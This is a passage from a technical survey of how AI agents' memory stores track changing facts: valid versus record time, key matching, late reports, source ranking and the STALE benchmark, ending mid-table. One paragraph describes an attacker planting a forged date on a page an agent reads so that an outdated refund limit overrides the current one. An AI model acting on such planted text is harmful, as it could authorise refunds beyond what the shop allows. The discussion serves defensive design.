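A good overall score does not show that separating valid time from record time caused it. Zep and Engram also extract facts, search in several ways and put only a small selection of the history in the prompt, and any of these could raise the score. To isolate the effect, a researcher would have to remove one of the two times, leave everything else unchanged and measure the difference. Rasmussen and colleagues did not do this for Zep, and Liuyin Wang states that Engram has not yet had a controlled test of its components.

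Ziming Wang removed parts of TOKI, but did not remove either valid time or record time on its own. On 1,444 questions from LoCoMo, another test of memory for long conversations, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 4.8% without the memory layer, which shows that the system needs a memory to answer such questions. On a sample of 50 questions, TOKI did not differ detectably from Zep, Graphiti or a third system, Mem0.

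Niksarli and Baheti compared searches with and without a valid-time filter, using ten questions of each type and checking whether the answer appeared in the top ten results. For knowledge-update questions, it did 80% of the time either way, because the updated values were still valid when the question came. For the eight temporal questions where both searches returned results, the answer appeared in the top ten five times without the filter and three times with it. They attribute the drop to their search method, which fetches 100 candidates, many of them outdated, before it checks dates. There was also little chance for the two times to differ in a useful way, because valid time was the date of the session and record time was when the researchers loaded the data, as set by the database's clock.

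Su and colleagues' test of their own system, TSM, comes closest to the missing comparison. TSM works out which period a question refers to and favours memories of events from that period, whatever the date of the conversation. When they switched off this ranking and filtering, overall accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.8%. Most of the loss was on temporal questions, where correct answers fell from 93 to 85 out of 133. Results on knowledge-update questions differed by only one answer out of 78. This suggests that event dates help a system find things that happened in a given period, but gives little evidence that they prevent outdated answers. The test also left the stored dates in place, so it measures the effect of using dates in search rather than the effect of storing them.

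Wu and colleagues had found a similar benefit for temporal questions when GPT-4o inferred a date range from the question and the search covered only that range. The share of relevant conversations that the search found rose by 7% to 11% on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the share mostly fell because the model often invented date ranges for questions that had none.

LongMemEval would be a poor test of record time even with the right comparison. It supplies sessions from earliest to latest, so the newest statement about a changed fact is usually the current one. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* (2026) restates a result from database theory that valid time alone can reproduce everything in a bitemporal store if and only if facts are recorded in the order they became valid. Late reports and corrections can break that order, and Murshed tests late reports separately. LongMemEval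 also has no category of questions about what the assistant believed on an earlier date. Yadav likewise left questions about the past out of the evaluation of MemStrata, a memory system that keeps facts that are no longer true partly to answer such questions.

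## Recognising that a new statement replaces an old one

Suppose the shop's memory contains the sentence "the support agent may refund up to $500", valid from 1 March with no end date. A manager then writes, "From 8 March, support can give back $100 at most." The program stores this with the correct start and arrival dates, but the $500 entry still has no end date, so a search for the limit on 9 March returns both amounts. To close the old entry, the program first has to recognise that both statements set the same limit, even though one says "refund" and the other says "give back".

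A database designer declares in advance which columns identify a fact, so the database can tell when a new entry replaces an old one. Sentences have no such columns, so many memory systems give each statement a key, such as "refund limit of the support agent", and treat statements with the same key as versions of one fact. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) distinguishes two errors in this process. In a missed merge, two statements about the same fact get different keys, and the old value stays active beside the new one. In a false merge, a statement gets the key of a different fact. For example, if the system files "the sales agent may refund up to $2,000" under the support agent's limit, it ends the support agent's existing limit while that limit is still in force.

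Sorting the search results by date and using the newest requires no keys, but it works only if the search fetches every version of the fact without also fetching a newer statement about something else. Murshed tried this on the changing Wikidata facts of StaleBench, taking the two most similar statements and ranking the later one first. The current version came first for 92.5% of the questions, up from 46.4%. But 423 of the 468 facts had exactly two versions, and the success rate on the 45 facts with three or more was 53.3%. A developer can't set the right number of results without knowing how many versions there are. Sorting also leaves the old versions in the results.

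### Why similarity is a poor matcher

Many systems, including Graphiti, search for memories similar to a new one and have a language model judge whether the new one contradicts them. In *FadeMem* (2026), for example, the model checks every stored memory whose cosine similarity to the new one exceeds a threshold, and a newer memory weakens any older one it contradicts.

Yadav tested how much the similarity score contributes, using 98 pairs of statements with known relationships:

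| The second statement | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| adds detail to the first | 22 | 0.94 |
| contradicts the first | 22 | 0.81 |
| restates the first | 32 | 0.80 |
| concerns something else | 22 | 0.48 |

Contradictions were slightly closer to the original than restatements, but the difference is too small to mean much with so few pairs. The overlap is a serious problem, since both groups ranged from about 0.5 to 1. A new port number changes one word of a sentence, whereas a restatement may change most of the words.

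Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59. This is the probability that a randomly chosen restatement has a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair of any other kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other kinds include 22 pairs about different things, which are easy to tell apart from restatements, so similarity does even worse on the remaining pairs. At the best threshold, a third of the pairs that the program would have accepted as restatements were something else.

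On Yadav's four tests with changed facts, systems that combined similarity with a language model as judge still gave the old value for 25% to 60% of the questions.

### Subject, relation and object

Yadav's own system, MemStrata, compares keys instead. Like Engram, it breaks each statement into three parts. A language model does this, and the object is the one value that could change. "The SESSION_TIMEOUT setting is 1800 seconds in config.toml" becomes:

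- Subject: the SESSION_TIMEOUT setting in config.toml
- Relation: is
- Object: 1800 seconds

The prompt's rules bar the model from putting the value in the subject, which takes care when the value is a name. For a function called get_user_by_id, the subject is "the function that looks up a user record by primary key" and the relation is "is named". If a programmer renames the function, the model should extract the same subject and relation from the new statement.

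The subject and relation form the key. As in Engram, a new fact replaces an active one if it has the same key but a different object. Yadav stresses that this rule needs no similarity threshold and no language model. That is true of the comparison, but a language model still writes the triples, so the rule works only if the model words the same subject the same way each time.

In the tests, the program stored an old and a new version of each fact and then asked for the current value. These are the shares of questions answered with the old value when the model had to give an answer:

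| What changed | Cases | Plain similarity search | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code | 30 | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 20 | 35% | 0% |
| Software versions | 20 | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 20 | 35% | 0% |

Yadav also switched off the rule and left the rest of the system unchanged. Average accuracy on the four tests, with the model free to decline, fell from 99% to 33%, about the same as plain search. This is good evidence that closing old facts caused the improvement.

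But the tests favoured the rule. Each was small, and Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata. More importantly, the two versions of each fact were identical except for the changed value. The program replaced the old fact correctly about 97% of the time with such sentences. In another test, which embeds the changes in ordinary prose, the model produced usable keys in only about 44% of cases. MemStrata answered 62% of those questions correctly, compared with 74% for a search that used a language model to re-rank its results. Yadav left this test out of the main results because it measures how well the model extracts keys rather than how well the rule works, but it may be the paper's most informative result for a developer whose agent reads ordinary prose.

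### When later statements use short names

StaleBench tests the matching step more closely. For each of the 995 statements about the 468 facts, the program now has to decide whether the statement is a new version of a stored fact and, if so, overwrite the old version. Murshed again counts how often the current version ranks first. A first result about a different fact counts as a miss. The correct answers come from Wikidata's dates, so they don't depend on the systems being tested.

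At first, every statement gives its subject's full name. In a harder version of the test, only the first statement about each fact does so, and later ones use a short form where one exists, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often the current version ranked first:

| How the program matches statements | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| No matching, plain similarity search | 46.4% | 11.1% |
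| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similar spelling | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| Table of known short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |
| Similar spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Table of short forms, also applied to the question | 99.4% | 91.2% |

Exact matching works almost as well as being told the right answer when statements use full names, but worse than a similarity threshold when they use short ones. The program can't find "Marcelo Ebrard" in a sentence that says only "Ebrard", so it stores the new statement as a separate fact. The question uses the full name, which is closer to the old statement than to the new one. As a result, an outdated version ranked first for 80.8% of the questions.

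The better methods use entity resolution, which means working out which person or thing a name refers to. The spelling method compares groups of three letters in the new statement with those in a list of full names, and needs no training or list of nicknames. Murshed writes that research on agent memory has not adopted such methods, but *H-Mem* (2026) describes a system that uses them when it stores a memory. The system first looks for an exact name match of a compatible type, then compares spelling and known aliases, and saves any new alias it finds.

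Even with perfect matching, the wrong fact ranks first for 17.3% of the short-name questions. After the update, the only statement left may be "Ebrard now occupies the office of ...", which a similarity search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss. The methods in the last two rows avoid this by resolving the name in the question too, then looking up that subject's entry directly. This reduced the spelling method's misses from 16.7% to 4.7%.

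Resolving names only in the question leaves old versions in the results. The current version came first 83.1% of the time, but 98.3% of the top-five result lists contained both old and current versions, because the program had not removed anything. Resolving names when writing to memory as well cut that share to 3.4%. This matters because a model that receives both versions without dates often answers with the old one.

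Several features of the test make matching easier than it would be in practice. The questions always give the full name, and the list of names contains only the subjects that the test asks about. Applying the spelling method to both statements and questions scored as well as perfect matching with the original list, but 19.7 points lower than perfect matching when Murshed extended the list to 2,995 names. Real nicknames are also harder to match than shortened names. Comparing letters will not connect "VR46" with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi, but a table of aliases can.

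The 468 facts also have 467 different subjects, so a program that identifies the subject has almost always identified the fact. An agent's memory usually holds several facts about the same subject. The shop's support agent has a refund limit, a limit on store credit and a list of approved couriers, and a program that matched only on "support agent" would let each of these replace the others.

### A language model as matcher

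Matching statements with a language model worked less well than the similarity threshold for both full and short names, although a developer might expect a model to handle both nicknames and properties. Murshed showed GLM-4.6 each new statement with the four most similar stored ones and asked which of them, if any, described the same fact. The current version ranked first for 84.6% of the questions with full names and 45.9% with short names. The right statement was usually among the four, so the search did not cause the poor results. The model made few false merges but missed many true ones, which left 27.6% of facts scattered over several entries with full names and 52.4% with short names.

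This result comes from one prompt and one model, which is no longer among the leading ones, and Murshed gave the model neither the list of names nor the table of short forms. The same model, GLM-4.6, did much better at a slightly different task. ERASE, a method that Murshed rebuilt from its published description, has a model decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts nearest to a new statement. On a subset of 150 facts, GLM-4.6 scored 95.3% with full names and 71.3% with short ones. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 14B, also deleted facts that the new statement did not mention, and for 13.3% of the facts no version appeared in the top five results. Performance evidently depends a great deal on how a developer puts the question to the model and on the choice of model.

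### The cost of wrong keys

Deng and Sinchaisri built Personal Fact Memory, a reference system for measuring what happens when keys are wrong. Their test messages concern meeting times, rooms, deadlines and similar details that change up to four times. For each of 1,200 unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", they examined the text that the memory would supply to the model.

When the store ignored keys, 70.3% of these prompts contained an outdated value, compared with none when the keys were correct. The test exaggerates the difference for an ordinary store because 80% of the facts in the test change. Deng and Sinchaisri therefore recalculated the share of clean prompts for a store where 70% of facts never change. They counted a prompt as clean if it contained the current value, no outdated value, and no value belonging to another person with the same first name. In such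 a store, 87.7% of prompts would be clean with keys and 60.3% without.

They then introduced errors into the keys at controlled rates:

| Error rate | Missed merges: prompts with an outdated value | Missed merges: clean prompts | False merges: current value lost | False merges: clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 87.7% | 0% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 79.7% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 73.0% | 12.5% | 71.3% |
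| 20% | 37.0% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 55.3% |

Missed merges and false merges spoil about the same number of prompts. A missed merge usually leaves both values in the prompt, so the model may detect the conflict. But a false merge leaves the current value out of active memory, and nothing in the prompt shows that it is missing.

Keys can also be too broad or too narrow. When one person had both a standup and a sync meeting, a key for "this person's meeting" merged the two, and only half of the prompts contained the right time. Adding the meeting type to the key restored all the current values. But narrow keys depend more on consistent wording. If somebody later reschedules the standup but calls it "the daily", a key containing "standup" won't match the new statement.

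Deng and Sinchaisri tested how well programs assign keys to messages that a language model had rewritten in more varied language. They compared a simple rule with four language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. The rule assigned a key only if it found a known name, a word for a known property and a value of the right type. It missed 245 of 1,268 messages but never chose a wrong key, and 78.1% of its prompts were clean. The models missed 5 to 25 messages, but 56.0% to 64.4% of their prompts were clean. They always identified the right person but sometimes chose the wrong property, most often by filing a room under the meeting time.

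Deng and Sinchaisri conclude that avoiding wrong keys matters more than catching every change, but the counts only partly support this. The best of the four models filed just 13 messages under the wrong key, and each of these can displace at most a couple of values. Yet 27.5% of the questions lost their current value, compared with 4.7% under the rule, so something besides these errors probably contributed.

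### Keys in open conversation

In these tests, the possible properties were known beforehand. Conversations about a user's life have no such list, so Deng and Sinchaisri also tried LongMemEval, using the 32 knowledge-update questions for which they could find both the old and new values verbatim. A language model had to name the entity and attribute in each user statement, and use the same wording whenever a property came up again.

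Qwen2 7B did not give the old and new values the same key for any of the 32 questions. It gave keys to 1,198 of the user's messages and used 1,025 different keys. Showing the model up to ten existing keys raised successful merges to two, or 6.2%, the highest rate of any method. It also increased false merges, as the share of keys that appeared in unrelated questions rose from 4.2% to 29.4%.

Outdated values therefore remained in 59.4% to 71.9% of the prompts, compared with 71.9% when the store did not try to update values. An ordinary keyword search that favoured recent messages matched the best system with keys, and both produced 25.0% clean prompts. The test had only 32 questions, so the differences between methods are within the margin of error, and larger models or a system trained to reuse keys may do better. Even so, the update rule that prevented every outdated value in the controlled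 test rarely applied here.

### Mem0 stopped replacing old memories

Mem0, a widely used memory product, no longer checks whether a new statement replaces an old one in its standard pipeline. In earlier versions, a language model compared each new fact with similar stored memories and decided whether to add it, update or delete an existing memory, or do nothing. Murshed found that release 2.0.11 skips this decision when storing new statements. It can only add memories at that point, and an update requires a separate command.

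Murshed gave each release two statements, first that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and then that he rides for TotalEnergies. Release 0.1.118 updated its memory and kept one entry, while release 2.0.11 kept both and ranked the old team first.

| 150 facts, 329 statements with full names | Release 0.1.118 | Release 2.0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Memories added / updated / deleted | 269 / 149 / 31 | 857 / 0 / 0 |
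| Memories at the end | 238 | 857 |
| First result states the current value | 57.3% | 48.0% |
| Top five contain old and current values | 59.3% | 94.7% |

The older release's advantage in the first result is smaller than its 149 updates suggest, because with the small model Murshed used, an update often marked a memory as changed but left the old text in place. With GLM-4.6 and a suitable extraction prompt, the older release put the current value first for 79.3% of the questions. Recognising the right fact is therefore no use unless the program also changes the stored text.

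Mem0 made the change in version 2.0.0, released on 14 April 2026, according to its release notes, *SDK & Tools*. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the company made it because comparing new facts with old ones was slow, and because updates and deletions sometimes destroyed useful information. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, for example, the agent should still understand "your old neighborhood". The new version keeps both facts and relies on search to rank the current one first.

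The company reports that its score on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions rose from 79.5% to 93.6%. But many other parts of the system changed at the same time, and LongMemEval accepts an answer that gives the old value along with the new one. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, Mem0 scored 35.7% for resolving contradictions at a length of a million tokens, its lowest result in any category at that length. These scores are for the company's hosted service, whereas Murshed tested the open-source library. The hosted service also seems to track some replacements, since its release notes mention links from a memory to the older ones it replaced.

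A bitemporal store avoids Mem0's objection to overwriting and deleting because it keeps the New York entry and adds an end date. But it can add that date only after detecting that the San Francisco entry replaces the New York one, and Mem0 removed that detection step.

### Where rules are enough

For many of an agent's most important memories, no program needs to infer a key from prose. A refund limit usually comes from a settings page or a database, where it already has an identifier. If the program that changes the limit also writes the new value to memory under that identifier, a simple comparison is enough to close the old value. The same is true of port numbers in a configuration file and permissions in an access-control system. A developer can also write the list of keys by hand when an agent has only a few dozen such facts. The good results of MemStrata on its templates and of Personal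 Fact Memory with correct keys apply to cases like these.

Preferences are harder because users mention them in passing and in their own words. An agent can use fixed keys for the few properties that affect purchases or permissions, such as the user's airline, and ordinary search for everything else. If the agent is unsure whether a statement concerns one of the fixed keys, it can ask the user before closing the old value.

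Some false merges will still happen, and they do the least damage if the program keeps the values it closes. When Murshed matched statements by a similarity threshold and overwrote the old ones, 73 of the 995 statements replaced a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared entirely. Marking old statements as invalid instead made the store about twice as large but, with a good matcher, did not reduce accuracy. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system that uses "soft" keys, which a language model infers from the text. The system can leave a conflict unresolved, and it retains old values so that it can reverse a mistaken merge. Somebody still has to notice the mistake, and it is easy to overlook that a current value is missing from the search results.

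## Changes reported late or out of order

On 20 March, the support agent's refund limit is still $200, which took effect on 8 March. While looking up a delivery rule that day, the agent reads a staff handbook page dated 1 January that gives the limit as $1,000. The program correctly identifies this figure as a refund limit for the shop's support agent and must now decide what to do with it.

The page is a late report because it was added to the memory after newer statements about the same fact. Agents often encounter late reports because they read old emails, manuals and tickets in whatever order a task requires.

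### How to file an old page

If the memory replaces the current limit with whichever one it received last, it ends the $200 limit on 20 March and makes $1,000 the current limit. The agent could then refund $900 without authority.

Storing both times is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the program correctly starts the page's valid time on 1 January but leaves the end open, as it would for any new limit. The $1,000 limit then covers every day since 1 January and has the latest record time, so it replaces the $500 and $200 rows. TOKI's last-writer-wins operator would make the same choice, because the open end makes the valid periods overlap.

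The page supports only the claim that the limit was $1,000 from 1 January until the next change, which in the store is the $500 limit of 1 March. The program should therefore add one row, with a valid time of [1 January, 1 March) and a record time of [20 March, open), and leave the other rows unchanged.

A simple ordering rule produces this result. To find the limit for a given day, the program takes all statements that start on or before that day and picks the one with the latest start. If several have the same start, it picks the one with the latest record time. With s for the start of validity and r for the record time, statement 1 beats statement 2 if

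s₁ > s₂, or s₁ = s₂ and r₁ > r₂.

On 20 March, the store holds four statements: $1,000 from 1 January, $500 from 1 March, and both $100 and $200 from 8 March. The last two have the latest start, and the $200 statement arrived later, so the limit is $200. The methods give these answers for three different days:

| Method | Limit on 1 February | Limit on 9 March | Limit on 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
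| Last arrival wins | no answer | $200 | $1,000 |
| Page inserted with an open end | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Order by start, then by record time | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |

Inserting the page with no end date does the most damage because it also changes the history. An auditor would conclude that a $900 refund on 9 March was within the limit.

### Missing dates and retractions

The ordering rule fails if the page has no date and the program uses the arrival date. The $1,000 limit is then given a start date of 20 March, later than any other, so it takes precedence. This default is common because it suits live conversation, where people mostly talk about the present. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, for example, the calling program supplies the valid time, typically the session's timestamp.

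*post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a search engine built on PostgreSQL, takes the opposite approach. The engine discards vague dates such as "later" on the grounds that "a wrong date is worse than no date", and treats a fact without dates as valid at all times. When facts conflict, it chooses between them by document order, which the developer supplies. Publication order would put the handbook page in its proper place. But if the developer uses the order in which the agent read the documents, the fact it read last will again take precedence.

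A document's date can mislead. If somebody reissues the handbook on 18 March with a new holiday calendar but an unrevised refund page, the old refund limit will have a date later than 8 March. People also misremember dates. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "two months ago" about something from three months ago. Its search therefore ranks facts from the stated period higher but does not exclude the rest. This makes an old fact easier to find, but it doesn't establish which of two limits is current.

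A recent message may also mention an old value without reinstating it, as in "we had more fraud when the limit was $1,000". In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a test of memory in voice agents, a new statement replaces an old value only if it has the same key, comes from a later event, is classified as an update and passes a score threshold.

Corrections cause a different problem. The rule handles the correction of 15 March because the $100 and $200 limits have the same start date. If the manager had written that the limit had been $200 since 7 March, the rule would have selected the mistaken $100 limit because it started later, on 8 March.

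A full retraction has no new value or start date. Suppose the manager writes on 21 March that both messages about a lower limit were meant for another shop, so the limit was $500 all along. Storing "$500 since 1 March" again has no effect, because the $200 statement starts later. The program needs a separate operation that identifies the withdrawn statements and ends their record time. The $500 limit then applies again from 8 March. An ordinary deletion doesn't restore the earlier limit. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, it closes the active version, which would leave the agent with no current limit.

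### Scrambled arrivals and scrambled dates

Murshed measured how much an agent's memory depends on each kind of order. One experiment on the StaleBench facts delivered the statements in random order but left their dates intact. Another kept the order and shuffled the dates among the statements. The table shows how often the current version ranked first when statements used full names:

| Method | Neither scrambled | Arrival order scrambled | Dates scrambled | Both scrambled |
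|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Two most similar statements, newest first | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
| Overwrite on arrival | 97.2% | 47.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Overwrite only if the new statement has a later date | 97.2% | 97.2% | 48.8% | 45.0% |

Both overwriting methods match statements by exact name and differ only in whether the program compares dates before it overwrites. When statements arrive out of order, comparing dates improves results by 50 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence for storing valid time separately from record time, since the program cannot make the comparison if the store records only when each statement arrived.

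Even with perfect matching, overwriting on arrival still fell to 47.2%. Marking old statements as invalid instead of overwriting them did not help either, because the program still used arrival order to decide which statement to mark.

The dates in this test were unusually good. They came from Wikidata and reached the program as a separate field, so it never had to work out a date from a phrase like "last Friday". When the dates were scrambled, the method that compares them did little better than plain search. A developer therefore has to judge whether the dates or the order of arrival is more reliable.

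The memory also has to take order into account when it selects statements, and not only when it displays them. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, prove this for a memory that keeps b of the m statements about a fact and selects them without regard to order, for example by similarity. They compare pairs of histories that differ only in the order of the last two statements, and show that the error rate is at least

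1/2 − b/(m − 1).

If a permission has changed 101 times and the memory keeps ten of the statements reporting those changes, the memory will be wrong at least 40% of the time, no matter how capable the model that reads it is. Keeping the last valid statement about each fact avoids this error.

### One confident wrong value

Few memories receive everything in random order, so Murshed also tried a milder case. For some of the facts, the newest statement arrived before the one it replaced, as when a handbook page turns up late:

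| Facts with a late report | Overwrite on arrival | Overwrite only if newer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 72.9% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 48.6% | 97.2% |

When each report overwrites the stored value on arrival, accuracy falls in exact proportion to the share of reports that are late. It drops from 97.2% with no late reports to 87.5% when 10% are late and 48.6% when half are, because each late report in effect replaces the current value of one fact with an outdated one.

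None of the top-five result lists contained both an old and a current value. Overwriting leaves one statement per fact, so after a late report the model receives only the outdated one. It has no second value to compare, as it would after a missed merge, so nothing indicates that the statement is outdated. A developer who monitors the memory for contradictions won't find any either.

Deng and Sinchaisri found the same effect with Personal Fact Memory, their store of meeting times, rooms and deadlines. They delivered the messages out of order for 30% of the facts and gave the program correct keys:

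| | In order | Out of order | Out of order, sorted by stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the current value | 99.8% | 84.6% | 99.8% |
| Prompts with an outdated value | 0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Clean prompts | 87.7% | 74.7% | 87.7% |

When a message restating an old value arrived late, the store stopped treating the newer value as active. The store still kept at most one active value per key, as guaranteed, but that value was sometimes wrong. Sorting messages by stated time instead of arrival time fully restored the results, though this method relies on the stated times being accurate.

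Deng and Sinchaisri also gave the prompts to two small language models. After out-of-order delivery, 13.3% of the prompts in this part of the test contained an outdated value, and the larger model repeated one in 13.3% of its answers. When they introduced matching errors instead, more prompts (18.3%) contained an outdated value, usually alongside the current one, but the same model repeated an outdated value in only 4.2% of its answers.

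### Rejecting old statements altogether

A program can also prevent late reports from overwriting anything by rejecting statements older than the current one. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, tested a memory system that has this kind of check, called a "temporal guard". If a language model decides to change a stored fact based on a statement older than the fact's last update, the guard changes the decision to "reinforce". The stored text then stays the same, and its confidence score rises by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

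The guard would keep the $200 limit, but the system would count the handbook page as further support for that limit even though the page contradicts it. The system would also lose the information that the limit was $1,000 in January.

One of the 30 test cases shows why an old document can be worth keeping. The system first reads that a customer chose the computing service ECS Fargate in March, then reads a January evaluation that compares Fargate with two alternatives. The system should keep the decision and add the customer's reasons for rejecting the alternatives, but a guard that leaves the text unchanged would omit those reasons.

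On average, the store contained 48.2% of the expected statements in this case, compared with 60.6% across all 30 cases. It contained 62.1% in a case about a delayed update and 64.5% in one about a retraction. Each of these three scores comes from a single case, which the researchers ran 11 times. They did not run the system without the guard, and the system also missed many statements for other reasons, so the scores are weak evidence of the guard's effect.

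### Ranking the sources

A person at the shop might ignore the handbook page for a reason unrelated to its date, namely that the manager's word counts for more than the handbook's. Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built this idea into a memory for coding agents. A language model extracts statements from conversations and documents, and fixed rules decide what happens to them. User messages, results from tools and code changes have trust level 3, documents level 2, and the agent's own messages and tool calls level 1. Each new statement falls under one of five rules:

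- **Restate:** it gives the current value again. The memory adds the source to the record.
- **Supersede:** it gives a different value, and its source is at least as trusted as the current one. The old value ends and the new one starts.
- **Dispute:** it gives a different value but comes from a less trusted source. The memory keeps it for audits and never retrieves it.
- **Introduce:** there is no current value, and the source has level 2 or 3. The value becomes current.
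- **Hold:** there is no current value, and only the agent itself has stated one. The value waits until a trusted source confirms it.

In the paper's example, a user says on day 1 that the payments service runs on PostgreSQL 14. On day 3 the agent reads a README file that lists version 12, which the memory marks as disputed. On day 9 a migration log shows version 16, which supersedes version 14. If someone asks on day 10 which version was running on day 6, the answer is still version 14.

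The same rules would reject the $1,000 limit even if the handbook page had no date, as long as the $200 limit came from the manager. If the $200 limit came from another document, both sources would have level 2, and the $1,000 limit would replace it because the page arrived later. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the ranking also prevents a newer, correct document from replacing a user's older statement. A handbook with a properly revised limit would therefore be disputed as well.

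The table compares LEDGER with other memories on simulated coding projects, with GPT-4.1 mini answering the questions in every case. The second row adds a search of the raw conversation when the ledger returns nothing for a question. The last column counts prompts containing a value that was outdated, too recent for the date being asked about, or from a less trusted source.

| Memory | Correct answers, 512 development questions | Correct answers, 526 held-out questions | Development prompts with a wrong value |
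|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 88.2% | 4 |
| LEDGER with conversation search | 94.3% | 91.1% | 16 |
| Entire history | 82.1% | 83.3% | 249 |
| Search of the transcripts | 74.8% | 78.5% | 195 |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 107 |

The ranking appears to have made a large difference where sources disagreed. Of the 67 development questions about such disagreements, the model answered 62 correctly with LEDGER and 31 with the entire history. With the history, it often relied on an old document or the agent's own guess instead of what the user said. But Islam and colleagues built both LEDGER and the test, in which only documents and the agent contradict the truth. The result shows that LEDGER follows its ranking, but not how often such a ranking is right in practice. The researchers also did not test LEDGER without the ranking to measure its effect.

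LEDGER does not separate valid time from record time. It ignores dates in the text and starts each value at the timestamp of the message, so "we migrated last Tuesday", written on Friday, becomes a migration on Friday. If asked which database was in use on Wednesday, LEDGER would then wrongly name the old one. Its good results come from a test in which every change is reported when it happens and sessions arrive in order, so this choice never causes an error.

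Guo and Guo's test also ranks sources. Language models read a log of who may write to which database, and an entry from a lower-ranked source cannot override one from a higher-ranked source. The researchers' rebuilt version of StateMem, a published memory system in which a model lets the most recent statement override earlier ones, scored at or near chance on the questions that depended on rank. In their test, unlike in LEDGER, a higher-ranked permission stops blocking lower-ranked entries once it expires.

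Their analysis also shows that mistakes about rank can last longer than mistakes about values. If a program misreads a value, the next accepted statement about the fact replaces it. But if the program mistakes a handbook page for a message from the manager, it accepts the $1,000 limit, and no later handbook page can replace that limit.

### False dates and the value of record time

If an agent orders records by their stated dates, whoever writes those dates can mislead it. An attacker who can get the agent to read a page needs only to write on it that the $1,000 limit took effect this morning. None of these tests includes a forged date. Murshed's shuffled dates introduce random errors across the whole store, whereas a forger would change a single date and leave the others credible.

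The text of a page can't alter its record time, so a reviewer could use record time to find everything that arrived with the forged page. But record time can't show that the claimed start date is false. Ranking sources is a better defence, because a handbook page then couldn't override the manager, whatever its date. A program could compare sources first, then start dates, and use record time only to break ties, though none of these studies tested that combination.

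The ordering rule needs record time only for corrections. StaleBench includes no corrections or retractions, and Deng and Sinchaisri's out-of-order test varied only the order in which changes arrived. The gains in both tests therefore come from using valid time instead of ordering statements by record time alone, which caused the errors.

Broader comparisons don't supply the missing evidence. Ziming Wang attributes a gain of 12.2 percentage points in Su and colleagues' TSM to separating the time of a conversation from the time of the events it mentions. But switching off event dates in TSM's search lowered its score by only 2.0 points, so most of the gain probably has other causes. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a memory that stored both times explicitly gave 72 correct answers out of 81, while one that described each fact's history in ordinary prose gave 79. According to the paper, the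 bitemporal memory did worse because it showed the model superseded values again.

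## Changes that nobody announces

Every change to the shop's refund limit eventually reached the agent's memory as a statement about the refund limit. People seldom report changes in their own lives so directly. In the example by Chao and colleagues, the cyclist who broke a leg never said they had stopped cycling. If that user now asks for a commuting plan, the assistant should still not suggest cycling.

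Suppose a bitemporal memory has one row recording that the user cycles to work and another recording that the user has a broken leg. Both rows have the correct start date and no end date. They have different keys, one for the commute and one for the user's health, so a rule that looks for matching keys never compares them. The cycling row therefore stays open, and a filter on valid time still returns it.

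### Two kinds of implicit conflict

Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. First, the new statement and ordinary knowledge about the world together rule out something that an earlier statement supported. With m for the new statement, K for world knowledge and v(a) for the old value of an attribute a, they write

m ⊨ₖ ¬v(a),

which means that anyone who accepts m and K must conclude that a no longer has the value v. Second, no message since the earlier statement has explicitly denied or corrected the old value.

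In a same-attribute (Type I) conflict, both statements concern one attribute. For example, a user first gives Seattle as their home, and some time afterwards talks about arranging the utilities at a new Portland apartment. A program could catch this conflict with the keys described earlier if it files the remark about utilities under the user's home city.

In a knock-on conflict, or Type II, the new statement changes one attribute and so invalidates another, as the broken leg does with the commute. Even perfect keys don't help, because the statements are about different attributes. Some knock-on conflicts require a bold inference. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by the dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday.

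### The STALE benchmark

STALE contains 400 scenarios, 200 of each kind. Language models wrote the statements and the conversations around them, and the researchers reviewed every scenario by hand. The two relevant conversations are mixed with 48 others in a history of about 150,000 tokens. The researchers screened the other 48 so that none of them reveals the change.

Each scenario comes with three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. For the cyclist, they would be:

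- **Noticing the change:** does the user still commute by bicycle?
- **Resisting a false premise:** since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- **Acting on the change:** can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

The third question is closest to an agent's ordinary work, because it mentions neither the bicycle nor the leg. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240. It was somewhat too strict on the third question, where it rejected a sixth of the answers that people accepted.

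The table shows selected results from May 2026. In each pair, the first figure is for same-attribute conflicts and the second is for knock-on conflicts. All four memory systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was old by then.

| System | Noticing | Resisting | Acting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
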